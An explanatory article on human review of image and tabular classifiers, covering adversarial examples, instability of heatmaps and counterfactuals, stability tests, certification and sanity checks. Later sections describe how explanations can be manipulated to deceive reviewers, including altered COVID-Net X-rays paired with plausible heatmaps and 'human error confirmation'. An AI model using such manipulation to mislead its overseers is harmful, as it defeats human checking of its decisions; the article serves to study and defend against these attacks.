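# Human Review and Debugging of Machine-Learning Models: Why Explanations Depend on Robustness

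## What human reviewers need from an explanation

Human review of a machine-learning model means checking its decisions, looking for its faults and correcting them. Practitioners call this human-in-the-loop when it is part of the model's normal use or development. A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples, and a modern one can have millions of adjustable numbers, so nobody can check it by reading through its workings. Reviewers rely instead on an explanation, which is any account of why the model gave an output, such as a coloured overlay on an image, an altered image, a list of features or a passage of text.

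Many models change their output when the input changes too slightly for a person to notice, and the explanation often changes too. If an explanation holds for one exact image but not for nearly identical ones, a reviewer can't learn much from it about the next image. The explanation's value therefore depends on the model's robustness, which is the size of the smallest input change that alters the model's output.

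### The reviewer's three jobs

Woods, Chen and Teuscher (2019), in *Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness*, trained a classifier, a model that assigns each input to a category, to find nodules in chest X-rays. A nodule is a small round shadow in the lung that may be a tumour. They trained the classifier, a neural network, on 247 X-rays from the Japanese Society of Radiological Technology, 154 of which contain one nodule each. The scoring rule allowed five candidate points per X-ray and counted a success if any of them lay within 2.5 cm of the nodule's centre. Under this fairly generous rule, the network found 66% of the nodules. A radiologist using it would have to catch the rest and dismiss the false alarms.

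Reviewers most often have to accept or reject a single decision. Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026), in *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed 11 radiologists in Thailand who use chest X-ray software every day and 10 specialists in medical AI. Several radiologists said they read the film and form a preliminary diagnosis, then look at the software's output and return to the film to compare. They stop if the software marks the spot that already worried them, but re-examine the film if it marks a different spot. Both groups considered the marked region and the software's confidence in the finding basic information for this check. Some radiologists also wanted the reason for a finding, such as whether the software had detected a calcified nodule or a soft-tissue mass.

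Looking for systematic faults is a different job because it concerns the model's behaviour over many patients. The radiologists complained of software that repeatedly mistook nipple shadows, electrocardiogram leads and bone artefacts for disease. Each of these is a failure mode, a describable group of inputs on which the model errs more than usual. Failure modes often come from a spurious feature, a pattern that occurs with a class in the data but is not part of what defines that class. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car classifier that relies on the highway in the background, when the core feature is the body of the car. As long as the test photographs come from the same source as the training photographs, the highway works nearly as well as the car's body for classification, so the accuracy figure does not reveal the problem.

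Repairing a fault is the most demanding use of an explanation, because the reviewer has to learn from it what to change. The radiologists said they needed to be able to report errors from inside the reading software. The AI specialists wanted those reports to include the type of error, the anatomical region and the likely cause, as well as whether the result was right or wrong.

European law will require providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people who oversee them can interpret the output correctly, detect and address anomalies, and disregard or override a result (European Commission, *Article 14*). This duty applies to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 and, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing, to AI inside medical devices from 2 August 2028.

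### Scores, gradients and the common kinds of explanation

An image classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel. From these it computes one number per category, the class score. A function called softmax then converts the scores into confidences that add up to 100%. It raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides by the total:

confidence in class i = e^(score i) / (sum of e^(score j) over all classes j)

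Softmax exponentiates the class scores, so a moderate shift in them has a drastic effect on confidence. Woods and colleagues give an example with 1,000 classes. If one class scores 10 and the other 999 score 0, the leading class has a confidence of 95.7%. If its score falls to 3.8, its confidence drops to 4.3%. If a rival class also rises to 6.2, the rival's confidence is 32.1% and the original class's is 2.9%. One of the AI specialists in Thailand cautioned that high confidence in a finding does not guarantee that the marked location is correct.

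A heatmap, also called a saliency map, marks the parts of an input that mattered most to the output. The simplest kind colours each pixel by the size of its gradient. The gradient of a class score gives, for each input number, how fast the score would rise or fall if that number alone changed slightly. It describes the model at one particular input.

Two methods from the mid-2010s improve on the raw gradient. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) divides an image into patches, hides different combinations of them and records how the classification changes. It then fits a simple linear model to those records and displays the patches with the most weight. Grad-CAM (Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping) also uses gradients, but takes them at a layer near the network's output, where each position represents a whole region of the image, and produces a smooth coloured blob.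 *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, a systematic review from July 2026, reports that Grad-CAM is still frequently used in medical imaging, but warns that such tools can be unstable and may highlight regions that correlate with a diagnosis without being evidence of disease.

A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the input that would have received a different output. For the nodule classifier, it could be the patient's own X-ray, altered just enough that the classifier no longer reports a nodule. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes strong counterfactuals from weak ones. A strong counterfactual is the closest input with a different classification. Finding it means finding the shortest change v to the input x such that x + v is classified differently from x. A weak counterfactual is any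 input with a different classification, near or far. Practical search programs usually cannot guarantee finding the closest one.

### Why tiny changes add up

By this definition, a counterfactual explanation can be very close to an attack. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to change the model's output. A person usually sees no difference between the original image and the altered one. Adversarial examples can also be physical objects. In 2018 a group called LabSix built one that a classifier got wrong from many angles and at many scales.

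Researchers measure the size of such a change, called the perturbation, in several ways. The L2 size is the straight-line distance between the original and changed inputs, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each input number. The root-mean-square error (RMSE) divides that distance by the square root of the number of inputs, which makes images of different sizes comparable. An RMSE of 0 means no change, and an RMSE of 1 is the difference between an all-black and an all-white image. Woods and colleagues describe 32-by-32-pixel photographs changed by an RMSE of 0.013 as generally indistinguishable from the originals.

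The standard way to find an adversarial example is projected gradient descent. The attacker computes the gradient of the model's error with respect to every pixel, changes the image slightly in the direction that raises the error, and repeats. If the image goes beyond the permitted distance from the original, the attacker moves it back to the nearest permitted point. The method requires full access to the model's internals. Engineers also use it to defend models by training them on the images it produces, which is called adversarial training. Evaluators use it to estimate robustness, but they can overestimate it because the search can miss closer adversarial examples.

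How can a change that nobody sees overturn a decision? Woods and colleagues answered with a calculation on a ResNet-18, a common image network, which they had trained on the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet photograph collection. Each image has 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values apiece, or 150,528 inputs. The mean size of the gradient was 0.051 per input. The successful attacks, which made the network favour a wrong class by a margin of 50%, changed each input by a mean of 0.0033. On a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, that is less than one of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. If the network behaves like a linear function over so short a distance, the small effects simply add:

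150,528 × 0.0033 × 0.051 ≈ 25

One class score can therefore move by up to about 25 points. An attacker who lowers the true class's score and raises another's can shift the two by a combined total of up to about 51 points. The measured combined shift averaged 26.1 points, roughly half of the estimate. In the softmax example above, a drop of 6.2 points was enough to cut a class's probability from near certainty to 4.3%.

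The direction of the change matters as much as its size. The total reaches 25 only when every pixel moves the score the same way. If the signs are random, most of the effects cancel, and the typical total grows with the square root of the number of inputs. That square root is 388 here, so on the same linear assumption, random noise of equal strength would move the score by less than a tenth of a point. A model can therefore pass every test with ordinary noise and still have almost no robustness.

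The measured 26.1 is firmer evidence than the formula, which Woods and colleagues treat as a loose guideline. The formula multiplies averages, wrongly treating the gradient and the change as unrelated, and it becomes less accurate as the network departs from linear behaviour. The average also does not show how widely gradients vary. The most sensitive input in each image had a gradient of 3.9 on average, about 76 times the mean.

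### Stability and recognisable content

Woods and colleagues applied LIME and Grad-CAM to one of the X-ray network's decisions. LIME returned a set of patches that made little intuitive sense. Grad-CAM highlighted what looked like the high-contrast border of the nodule, which is a sensible place for a radiologist to look. The researchers then attacked the network by making an imperceptible change to the same X-ray, which reversed the output. The altered areas did not correlate well with the regions that LIME and Grad-CAM had marked.

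They concluded that neither heatmap reliably showed what drove the decision. An explanation that does show this is usually called faithful. Their conclusion is disputable, because a heatmap could be right about the unmodified X-ray even if the attack works through pixels that had played no part until then. But a radiologist still couldn't rely on that heatmap to predict how the network would treat the next, slightly different film.

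A useful explanation must be stable, meaning that it stays nearly the same when the input barely changes. It must also show something a person can recognise, such as the border of a nodule or the edge of a rib. Discussions of explanation often conflate these two requirements, although an explanation can easily meet one without meeting the other.

The need for stability is clearest when people act on an explanation. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account who is refused a bank loan. The bank gives her a counterfactual explanation, which is that she would have received the loan with $14,000 in the account. She plans to save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34. Her plan assumes that the explanation will still hold when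 she is two years older, and that having slightly more than $14,000 won't hurt her application. The counterfactual alone guarantees neither, and she has no way to check.

Her difficulty has a mathematical counterpart. Working on tabular data, Günther and colleagues (2025) proved that the gradient at a single point gives no information about a model's predictions elsewhere unless something limits how fast the gradient can change. One can bend any differentiable function within a tiny region around the point, giving it any gradient there, without changing its predictions at a given finite set of other inputs. The same explanation is therefore compatible with any behaviour at those inputs. Weak counterfactuals fail for a similar reason. The explanation becomes informative if the model is simple enough or if there is a guarantee of stability around the point. The theorem does not cover images,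 but the X-ray example shows the same problem there.

How often explanations are unstable varies considerably between models. *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (2026) reports that, in tests on text models, minor changes to the input altered the explanation in 47% of cases for encoders, a family of smaller models that classify text. For decoders, the family behind chatbots, the rate was 73.4% lower on average, and it fell further as model size increased. In *Overcoming Adversarial Attacks for Human-in-the-Loop Applications*, McCoppin, Kennedy and colleagues (2023) point out that anyone who wants to mislead a reviewer can exploit this kind of instability.

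A stable explanation can still be unusable. Suppose a nodule classifier multiplied each pixel of a 256 by 256 X-ray region by a fixed weight and added up the results. Its gradient would be the same for every image, so a gradient explanation would be perfectly stable and, together with a single prediction, would determine the whole model. Yet a picture of those 65,536 weights could look like random noise, and a radiologist could neither check it against anatomy nor derive a correction from it. Mucsányi and colleagues give an example from the patient's side: even if ten AI doctors diagnosed stomach cancer, most people would want someone to point out the cancer in the scan before they agreed to chemotherapy. The Grad-CAM image of the nodule has the opposite defect, because it shows something familiar but may not hold for the next X-ray.

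### Teaching through shared concepts

Galois' *Should It Be Easier to Trust Machines or Harder to Trust Humans?*, an essay developed from a November 2021 workshop talk, argues for putting recognisable, robust concepts ahead of explanation. It begins with driving examiners, who license people for doing the right thing in a range of situations without examining the reasons behind each decision. The reasons a driver gives after an accident may be unreliable, the essay argues, because people confabulate, sincerely telling stories that the evidence does not support. Trust cannot rest on a good record alone either, because machine learning already matched or surpassed people on some tasks, such as identifying skin lesions, yet was still trusted less.

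The essay argues that people trust one another because they can teach one another. A driving instructor tells a careless novice to treat a situation as dangerous because there is a pedestrian in the crosswalk. The instructor counts on the novice to understand "pedestrian" and "crosswalk" in the same way, to recognise them later in other weather and from other angles, and to drive differently next time. The essay writes the rule as one line of code: `danger = crosswalk.contains(pedestrian)`. Computers have always been good at rules like this, but the concepts the rule uses are harder. If an invisible change to the input can make a model classify a pedestrian as something else, teaching it the rule achieves nothing. Galois concludes that robust concepts have to come first, and that LIME and Grad-CAM do not help to build them, because their results are valid for one input but not for the inputs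 close to it.

This account is persuasive about repair for the X-ray reviewer. A reviewer can easily state the rule "Do not report nipple shadows," but a network cannot use it without a dependable representation of a nipple shadow. The account is less convincing about trust in general. The radiologists interviewed by Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong wanted to correct the software, but they based their trust first on its accuracy on particular findings, and some expected to trust it more if it explained its output. A study of 11 radiologists is too small to settle the matter, but it is evidence against dismissing explanation altogether. Human reasons can also be useful despite confabulation, because a colleague can check a stated reason against the film.

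The essay said in 2021 that there was no direct way to teach a network beyond changing the training data and a small amount of interactive labelling. That is now out of date, because people can give language models a rule in ordinary words. Mucsányi and colleagues describe chain-of-thought prompting, in which a few worked examples with their reasoning lead a model to reason through the next question and often answer it correctly. Rules are now much easier to state, but a reviewer still has nothing stable to attach a rule to in an image classifier whose "nodule" disappears after a change of less than one brightness level.

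## Testing whether an explanation is stable

To test whether an explanation is stable, a reviewer explains one decision, makes a change to the input that is too small to matter, and explains the decision again. The prediction has to stay the same, because a different decision would naturally have a different explanation. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) expresses failure of this test as two conditions: f(x′) ≈ f(x), but g(f, x′) differs visibly from g(f, x), where f is the model, g is the explanation method, x is the original input and x′ is the changed input. An ordinary adversarial example doesn't meet the first condition because it changes the prediction.

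### Why the explanation moves and the prediction does not

Take a model with two inputs and the output

f = x1 + 0.03 sin(100 x2)

Consider the function f(x1, x2) = x1 + 0.03 sin(100 x2), whose second term never adds or subtracts more than 0.03. Its gradient is (1, 3 cos(100 x2)). At x2 = 0 the gradient is (1, 3), so a gradient explanation ranks x2 as three times as important as x1. With x1 fixed, increasing x2 to 0.0157 raises f by only 0.03, but the gradient becomes (1, 0) and x2 seems irrelevant. At x2 = 0.0314, f is back to its original value, but the gradient is (1, −3) and x2 now seems to lower the output.

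The ripple is shallow, but its slope changes quickly. Curvature measures how fast the gradient changes with the input. Here the curvature is at most 0.03 × 100² = 300, so over a distance of 0.0314 the gradient can change by no more than 300 × 0.0314, or about 9.4. The actual change is 6.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) proved in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* that a bound of this form also holds for neural networks. The gradient is perpendicular to the surface formed by all inputs with the same output. When the input moves along this surface, the gradient's direction changes by at most the surface's largest curvature times the distance travelled. That distance follows the surface, so it can be much longer than the straight line between two images that look alike. A follow-up, *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Dombrowski, Anders and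 colleagues, 2020), gives a more general bound that also covers small changes in the output. It multiplies the length of the path by the largest size of the Hessian, the table of the model's second derivatives.

Most image networks use a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Such a network consists of flat pieces that meet at creases, which are worse than ripples because the gradient jumps whenever the input crosses one. The 2019 theorem covers only networks that use softplus, a rounded version of ReLU, and the limit it sets grows without bound as softplus gets closer to ReLU.

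In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) analysed a simple one-layer model and found that a worst-case change to the inputs disturbs the explanation more as the number of inputs grows. Tiny effects add up across the inputs, which is also what makes adversarial examples possible. In the one-layer model, the change that most disturbs the explanation also most disturbs the prediction. In deeper networks, these two changes point in different directions and can be at right angles, so a change to the inputs can alter the explanation without altering the prediction.

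### Running the test

The reviewer first chooses a change small enough that nobody would expect a different explanation. The instrument's measurement error is a sensible guide to the size. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026), which examines software for detecting network intrusions, sets the scale of the change for each feature at 1% of its interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of its values. It varies only nine continuous traffic statistics and leaves yes-or-no flags and counts unchanged.

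Requiring the model to predict the same class after a change is a weak condition, since its confidence could fall from 99% to 51% without changing the class. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* therefore also requires similar confidence. For each of 100 traffic records, it generates ten candidate changes and keeps at most five that meet its conditions.

The tester first applies random changes to the input because they imitate ordinary noise, then uses projected gradient descent to search for worst-case changes. This search maximizes the difference between the explanations before and after the change, instead of the model's error. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a careful version that applies a penalty during the search if the predicted class loses its lead over the runner-up. The procedure restarts the search from several points and, at the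 end, shrinks any change that still alters the class.

The search uses second derivatives to choose a direction, but in a ReLU network these are zero except at points where a unit switches on or off. Both Ghorbani et al. and Dombrowski et al. (2019) therefore replaced ReLU with softplus during the search, then tried the resulting image on the original network. A tester who doesn't make this replacement may fail to find an image that changes the explanation and wrongly conclude that the explanation is stable.

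Some methods also give different explanations when the input does not change. SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features by a rule from game theory, usually relies on random sampling, as LIME does. *RoSHAP* (2026) estimates the spread of each SHAP score from repeated analyses and favours features that are consistently strong. A reviewer should therefore explain the unmodified input several times and subtract the variation among those explanations before attributing any difference to a change in the input.

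Three scores are common:

- **Top-k overlap** is the share of the k highest-ranked features that stay in the top k. The Jaccard version divides the features common to both lists by all the features on either list. If four of five survive, the plain overlap is 80% and the Jaccard score is 4/6, or 67%.
- **Rank correlation** compares the two complete rankings. It is 1 if they are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.
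- **The local Lipschitz ratio** divides the change in the explanation by the change in the input and takes the largest value found nearby.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed the third score, which in symbols is

L(x) = largest value of ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖ over all x′ close to x

For the two points in the sine example, the ratio is 6 / 0.0314, or about 191. No value is good or bad in itself, so the ratio is mainly useful for comparing methods. The tester must first put the explanations on a common scale, because multiplying every importance score by ten also multiplies the ratio by ten. For categorical data, where tiny changes are meaningless, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola compare each case with nearby cases in the test set.

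### How far explanations moved

Early experiments found that small changes to an image could greatly change the explanation. Ghorbani and colleagues took 512 ImageNet photographs that a network called SqueezeNet classified correctly. They explained each classification with the plain gradient, with Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a reference image to the real one, and with DeepLIFT, which passes relevance backwards through the layers. Then they randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by 8 brightness levels out of 256. For all three methods, on average less than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000.

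In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, two unrelated maps would share only about 2% of their top 1,000 pixels by chance, so these maps still overlapped more than unrelated ones would. Ghorbani and colleagues also observed that random noise left the overall shape of the maps largely intact, so a reviewer looking at a coloured overlay might have noticed little change.

Worst-case changes of the same size were far more effective. The attack with the most visible effect moved the map's centre of mass as far as possible from where it started. Another attack moved the heatmap for a photograph of a trailer truck onto a cloud above the truck, while the network still classified the image as a trailer truck. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three methods to disturb. Explanations that list influential training images were also unstable. In a test on 200 photographs of roses and sunflowers, an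 attack left an average of only two of the five most influential images in the top five.

Dombrowski and colleagues (2019) altered images to produce heatmaps chosen in advance, such as making a dog photograph's heatmap match that of a cat photograph. They did this on 100 images for each of six explanation methods. The predicted class never changed, and the network's outputs typically moved by about a thousandth. Someone could use this method to deceive a reviewer, but the result also shows how little a network's output constrains its gradient. In the 2020 follow-up, random noise of 0.5% to 2.5% of the input range reduced the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 classifier (one for small photographs in ten categories) comparatively little, while the similarity between its heatmaps fell markedly.

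Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola searched for the nearby inputs where explanations were least stable. In one clear case, a ResNet classified two almost indistinguishable photographs as a bull mastiff, with probabilities of 0.7308 and 0.7307, yet their gradient maps looked very different. Across their experiments, methods that query the model on altered inputs, such as LIME, were more unstable than those using gradients. They attributed LIME's instability to its coarse patches, each of which is either in the explanation or out of it. Random sampling may also account for part of the gap. But they gave LIME and SHAP only 40 evaluations per search, against 200 for the other methods, so these two could be even less stable than they found.

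### Is an unstable heatmap wrong or only local?

Woods and colleagues designed their chest X-ray test differently, using an attack meant to change the model's output. They reasoned that if a heatmap marks what a decision depends on, an attack that reverses the decision should mainly alter the marked regions. The changes made by their imperceptible attack matched neither the region marked by Grad-CAM nor the one marked by LIME.

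The sine example shows that the heatmap and the attack can both be right, because hiding an input is a different test from changing it slightly. Suppose x1 = 1 and x2 = 0. Setting x1 to zero lowers f by 1, whereas no change to x2 can move f by more than 0.03. An explanation method that hides inputs, such as LIME, will correctly pick x1. An attacker who can move only one input, and by only 0.01, will pick x2, because that raises f by 0.025, compared with 0.01 for x1. In an X-ray, small effects like this across many pixels can add up and reverse the decision. Grad-CAM's map is also too coarse to show a fine pattern of pixel changes.

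Ghorbani and colleagues defend the plain gradient on similar grounds. They argue that the map correctly gives the network's sensitivity at each image, and that the difference between the maps comes from the network. *Input-Dependent Fisher Information for Local Sensitivity Analysis of Medical Image Classifiers* (2026) compares maps before and after an attack and cautions that a low correlation shows sensitivity to that particular attack but is not enough to determine whether a map is faithful.

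So the X-ray comparison is better evidence that the heatmaps are local than that they are wrong. But it is weak evidence either way, because it relies on a visual comparison of one film. A stronger test would attack only the marked region, then only the rest of the image, and measure how large each attack must be to reverse the decision. If the attack outside the region could be just as small, the marked region would not be what keeps the decision from changing.

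Whether locality is a defect depends on the reviewer's job. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argue that an engineer who wants to trace one output back to its inputs needs an exact account, including any background noise the model used. Someone who wants to understand both the model and the phenomenon it models needs to know which features the model uses consistently, so the explanation may have to be more stable than the model. A radiologist deciding how far to trust the software on future films needs this second kind of explanation.

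### Smoothing the explanation

The simplest remedy is averaging. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input many times, computes a map for each noisy copy and takes the mean. In the sine example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 shrinks the x2 part of the gradient from 3 to about 0.03. The averaged gradient is (1, 0.03) at x2 = 0 and (1, −0.03) at x2 = 0.0314, so x1 dominates at both points. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that such averaging bounds the Lipschitz ratio from above. The bound falls as the noise grows and does not depend on the number of inputs.

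Dombrowski and colleagues (2019) obtained a similar effect by replacing ReLU with a strongly smoothed softplus only while computing the explanation. For manipulated images, this restored the original explanation maps. The method takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, while SmoothGrad takes one of each for every noisy copy, typically 10 to 50 copies. Explanations smoothed by either method remained much harder to manipulate, even when the attack targeted them directly. Engineers can also reduce the model's curvature during training, but this changes the model as well as its explanation.

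Smoothing nearly removes the ripple from the gradient, but the model still responds to it, so the smoothed map lacks evidence needed by anyone trying to find out why the model is easy to attack. The map describes the model's average behaviour in a neighbourhood, which is often what a reviewer wants, but it should be labelled as an average.

Papers on newer methods report much larger gains. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, from November 2026, reports that its proposed variant was the most stable under attack on every ImageNet network and every measure. It beat the next-best method by a factor of about 90 on average. The test used one kind of search to find attacks, and a better search might find more damaging ones.

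### Certified stability

A certificate replaces the search with a proof that no change up to a stated size can move the explanation beyond a stated limit. Wicker, Heo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks*, compute one for gradient explanations. They replace each input number with an interval and carry the intervals forwards through the network and backwards through the gradient calculation. This gives lower and upper bounds for every entry of the gradient and takes about as much computation as four ordinary predictions. The bounds are always valid but can be much wider than necessary, so failing to certify an explanation does not prove that it is unstable.

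Another approach uses random noise and works with any heatmap method. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, reduce each heatmap to two labels, with 1 for pixels in the top K% and 0 for the rest. They repeat this on 100 noisy copies of the image. A pixel receives a certificate if its label is the same with a probability above a threshold τ, and otherwise the method abstains. For noise with standard deviation σ, the certificate covers every change with an L2 size below

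R = σ Φ⁻¹(τ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With their usual settings, σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.75, R is 0.15 × 0.674, or about 0.10.

Spread over the 150,528 numbers of an ImageNet photograph, this radius is an RMSE of about 0.00026, less than a tenth of one brightness level. Robustness measurements by Woods and colleagues imply that an RMSE of roughly 0.0006 is enough, on average, to change a standard ResNet-18's correct classification, so the certified radius is a little under half of that. Anani and colleagues also tested larger radii, at which the share of certified pixels fell for most methods. Among 12 methods on five ImageNet networks, the best compromises were LRP, which distributes the class score backwards through the layers, and RISE, which covers random parts of the image and averages the effects. At the level of individual pixels, nearly all the other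 methods that pass signals backwards through the network had almost no certified pixels.

In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) certify a different property, whether a prediction stays the same when more of the input is revealed. They divide an image into 196 patches, keep the 49 that the explanation ranks highest and hide the rest, then reveal a few more and check whether the network's prediction changes. In one case, the network classified an image as a loggerhead sea turtle from LIME's patches alone, but revealing three more changed the prediction to coral reef. An explanation is hard-stable at radius r if no addition of up to r patches changes the prediction. Soft stability is the share of such additions that leave it unchanged.

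Soft stability is easy to estimate by drawing additions at random. To be within ε of the true share with probability 1 − δ, the tester needs

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

samples. For ε = δ = 0.05 that is 738, regardless of the size of the image or the network. If the tester only wants to confirm that changes of prediction are rare, ln(δ) / ln(1 − ε) samples suffice, or 59 for the same values, provided that none of them changes the prediction. Jin and colleagues present this as a certificate for hard stability, but it is weaker than the name suggests. There are about 530,000 ways to reveal up to three of the 147 hidden patches. Even after 59 clean samples, as many as 26,000 of them could still change the prediction, and an attacker would need only one.

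The older alternative gives a true worst-case guarantee, but only for a smoothed model that sees a random fraction λ of the patches at a time. The guarantee covers at most 1/(2λ) added patches, so covering two requires showing the model only a quarter of the image at a time, which substantially lowers its accuracy.

On image networks, LIME and SHAP had higher soft stability than the gradient methods, whereas Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found LIME among the least stable. These findings are compatible because the two studies measured different things. LIME's list of patches can change a great deal when the photograph changes slightly, while each list is still sufficient to support the prediction. A reviewer who reads that an explanation is "stable" needs to know what changed in the test and what stayed the same.

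Work in 2026 has extended guarantees to particular cases. For text classifiers that vote over random subsets of the words, *EnsembleSHAP* (2026) guarantees that a certain share of the words an attacker has altered will appear among those marked as important. The share shrinks as the attacker alters more words. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) argues that a guarantee for the prediction does not carry over to the explanation. It certifies stability by smoothing the explanation and calibrating the Lipschitz ratio on data, which requires no bound on the whole network. The open directions listed in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (July 2026) still include certified limits on how far a whole map can change, although Wicker and colleagues already had such limits for gradients on the networks their method can handle.

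### Stable maps that explain nothing

A program that always highlighted the centre of the image, without using the model, would pass every test described so far. Its top-k overlap would be 100%, its Lipschitz ratio would be zero, and it would easily be certified as stable.

Anani and colleagues found something close to this in their experiments. When they computed the gradient at the last spatial layer of a ResNet-18, the maps were nearly constant grid patterns, yet they had some of the highest certification rates. When the researchers joined four photographs of different classes into one image, the maps pointed to the right photograph no more often than chance. A deletion test, which removes the marked pixels and records how far the network's confidence drops, did not expose the problem. Confidence fell steeply, probably because removing pixels in a grid damages any picture. *Faithful Faithfulness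 Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, warns that deletion tests also depend on how large the deleted pieces are and what replaces them.

A more direct check is to damage the model and see whether the explanation changes. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced the learned weights of the image network Inception v3 with random numbers, working from the output back to the input in 17 stages. This erased what the network had learned, so a heatmap that explained that learning should have changed completely. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM heatmaps did change. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, produced the same heatmap throughout, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies that heatmap by Grad-CAM's.

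The unchanged maps looked convincing because they traced the outlines of objects. Adebayo and colleagues found them very similar to the output of an edge detector, a standard image filter that uses no trained model. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several stages, so a reviewer judging by eye would have missed that the signs of the values had been scrambled almost at once and that the signed rank correlation had fallen to zero.

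In a second check, they shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorise them with over 95% accuracy. These networks could not have learned what a digit looks like, yet Guided Backpropagation still marked most of the strokes of a handwritten zero as evidence for the classification.

Later work has narrowed what these checks can prove. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that the outcome depends on how the weights are randomised. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that it also depends on the images. If a picture contains a single object on a plain background, even a random network may produce a map of that object, because there is little else to mark. The researchers built pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label. On these, Guided Backpropagation marked the correct object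 and passed. A failed randomisation check is a reason to distrust a method on similar images and tasks, but not to reject it everywhere. A reviewer of chest X-rays could build a comparable test by adding an artificial mark to some films, then training one network to detect the mark and another to detect nodules. The reviewer would then check that the two networks' heatmaps differ on the same film.

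## Judging when a manipulated explanation could mislead a reviewer

An attacker who can change an explanation still has to convince the person who reads it. A radiologist would probably be suspicious of a heatmap that marks an empty corner of a chest X-ray. Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2021), in *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples*, worked out which manipulations could fool a person who sees the input, the model's output and the explanation together. They later expanded the work into a journal review with illustrated attacks, *Adversarial Attacks in Explainable Machine Learning* (2025).

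### Comparing the model, the person and the truth

The framework compares the class the model predicts for an input x, f(x), with the class the person would choose, h(x), and the true class, y. An ordinary adversarial example makes the model misclassify an input that the person would classify correctly, so f(x) ≠ h(x) = y. A competent person who sees the output will notice the error, and the attack then does harm only if that person can't step in. For example, an altered traffic sign endangers a self-driving car only if the driver fails to take over in time.

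An attacker can also exploit a reviewer's own mistake. Suppose a doctor misreads a difficult scan that the model classifies correctly. If an attacker changes the model's output to match the doctor's mistake, the model and the doctor agree on a wrong answer, so f(x) = h(x) ≠ y. Vadillo and colleagues call this human error confirmation. It could exploit a habit of the radiologists interviewed in Thailand, who stop looking once the software marks the spot that already worried them. The attack is hard to target because the attacker has to guess which mistake the doctor will make.

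When a prediction comes with an explanation, we also need to ask whether the marked features would be a reason to choose the predicted class, and whether the reviewer would accept the explanation because it resembles the reason they would give. The answers can differ, and an attacker may need only one of them to be yes.

### A right answer with a wrong reason

Vadillo and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant whose salary is too low. The model correctly refuses the loan, but the explanation is that she is too young. Checking the decision would not expose the misleading explanation, because the decision is correct. A lender might plausibly treat youth as a risk, and the applicant doesn't know the bank's criteria, so she has no grounds for doubting the explanation. She might wait a few years, apply again on the same salary and be refused again.

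A manipulated counterfactual explanation could mislead a reviewer by recommending a change that would not alter the model's decision. An attacker may also want to harm the model's reputation by attributing a sound refusal to the applicant's race or religion. Conversely, a manipulated explanation may give a respectable reason to hide the model's use of race or religion.

### A wrong answer with a matching reason

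In the journal review's medical case, Vadillo and colleagues attacked COVID-Net, which classifies chest X-rays as Covid-19, other pneumonia or normal with 92.6% accuracy. They started with an X-ray that the network correctly classified as Covid-19 and used Grad-CAM to produce a heatmap explaining the result. An ordinary attack changed the class to "normal", but it also moved the heatmap onto mostly irrelevant parts of the X-ray, which could have made a reviewer suspicious.

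They then searched for image changes that controlled both the class and the heatmap. The network classified one altered film as "normal", with a heatmap spread roughly evenly over both lungs. A reviewer could easily take this to mean that the network had examined both lungs and found no disease. Whether a heatmap is convincing depends on the class it accompanies. With the class "Covid-19", the same heatmap would have been of little use because it would not have shown where the disease was.

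Another altered film kept the correct class, but its heatmap covered only the right half of the original region. A doctor who relied on it could underestimate how far the disease had spread and choose the wrong treatment. This resembles the loan case, and it matters most where people need the reason more than the class. In predictive maintenance, for example, engineers who know that a machine will fail still have to know why.

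These examples show that an attacker can produce such combinations, but they are weaker evidence that reviewers would believe them. Two doctors assessed the X-ray attacks and supported the researchers' claims, but nobody measured how often a radiologist would accept the altered result. The dataset also has no reference heatmaps, so the researchers assumed that the original heatmap was reasonable.

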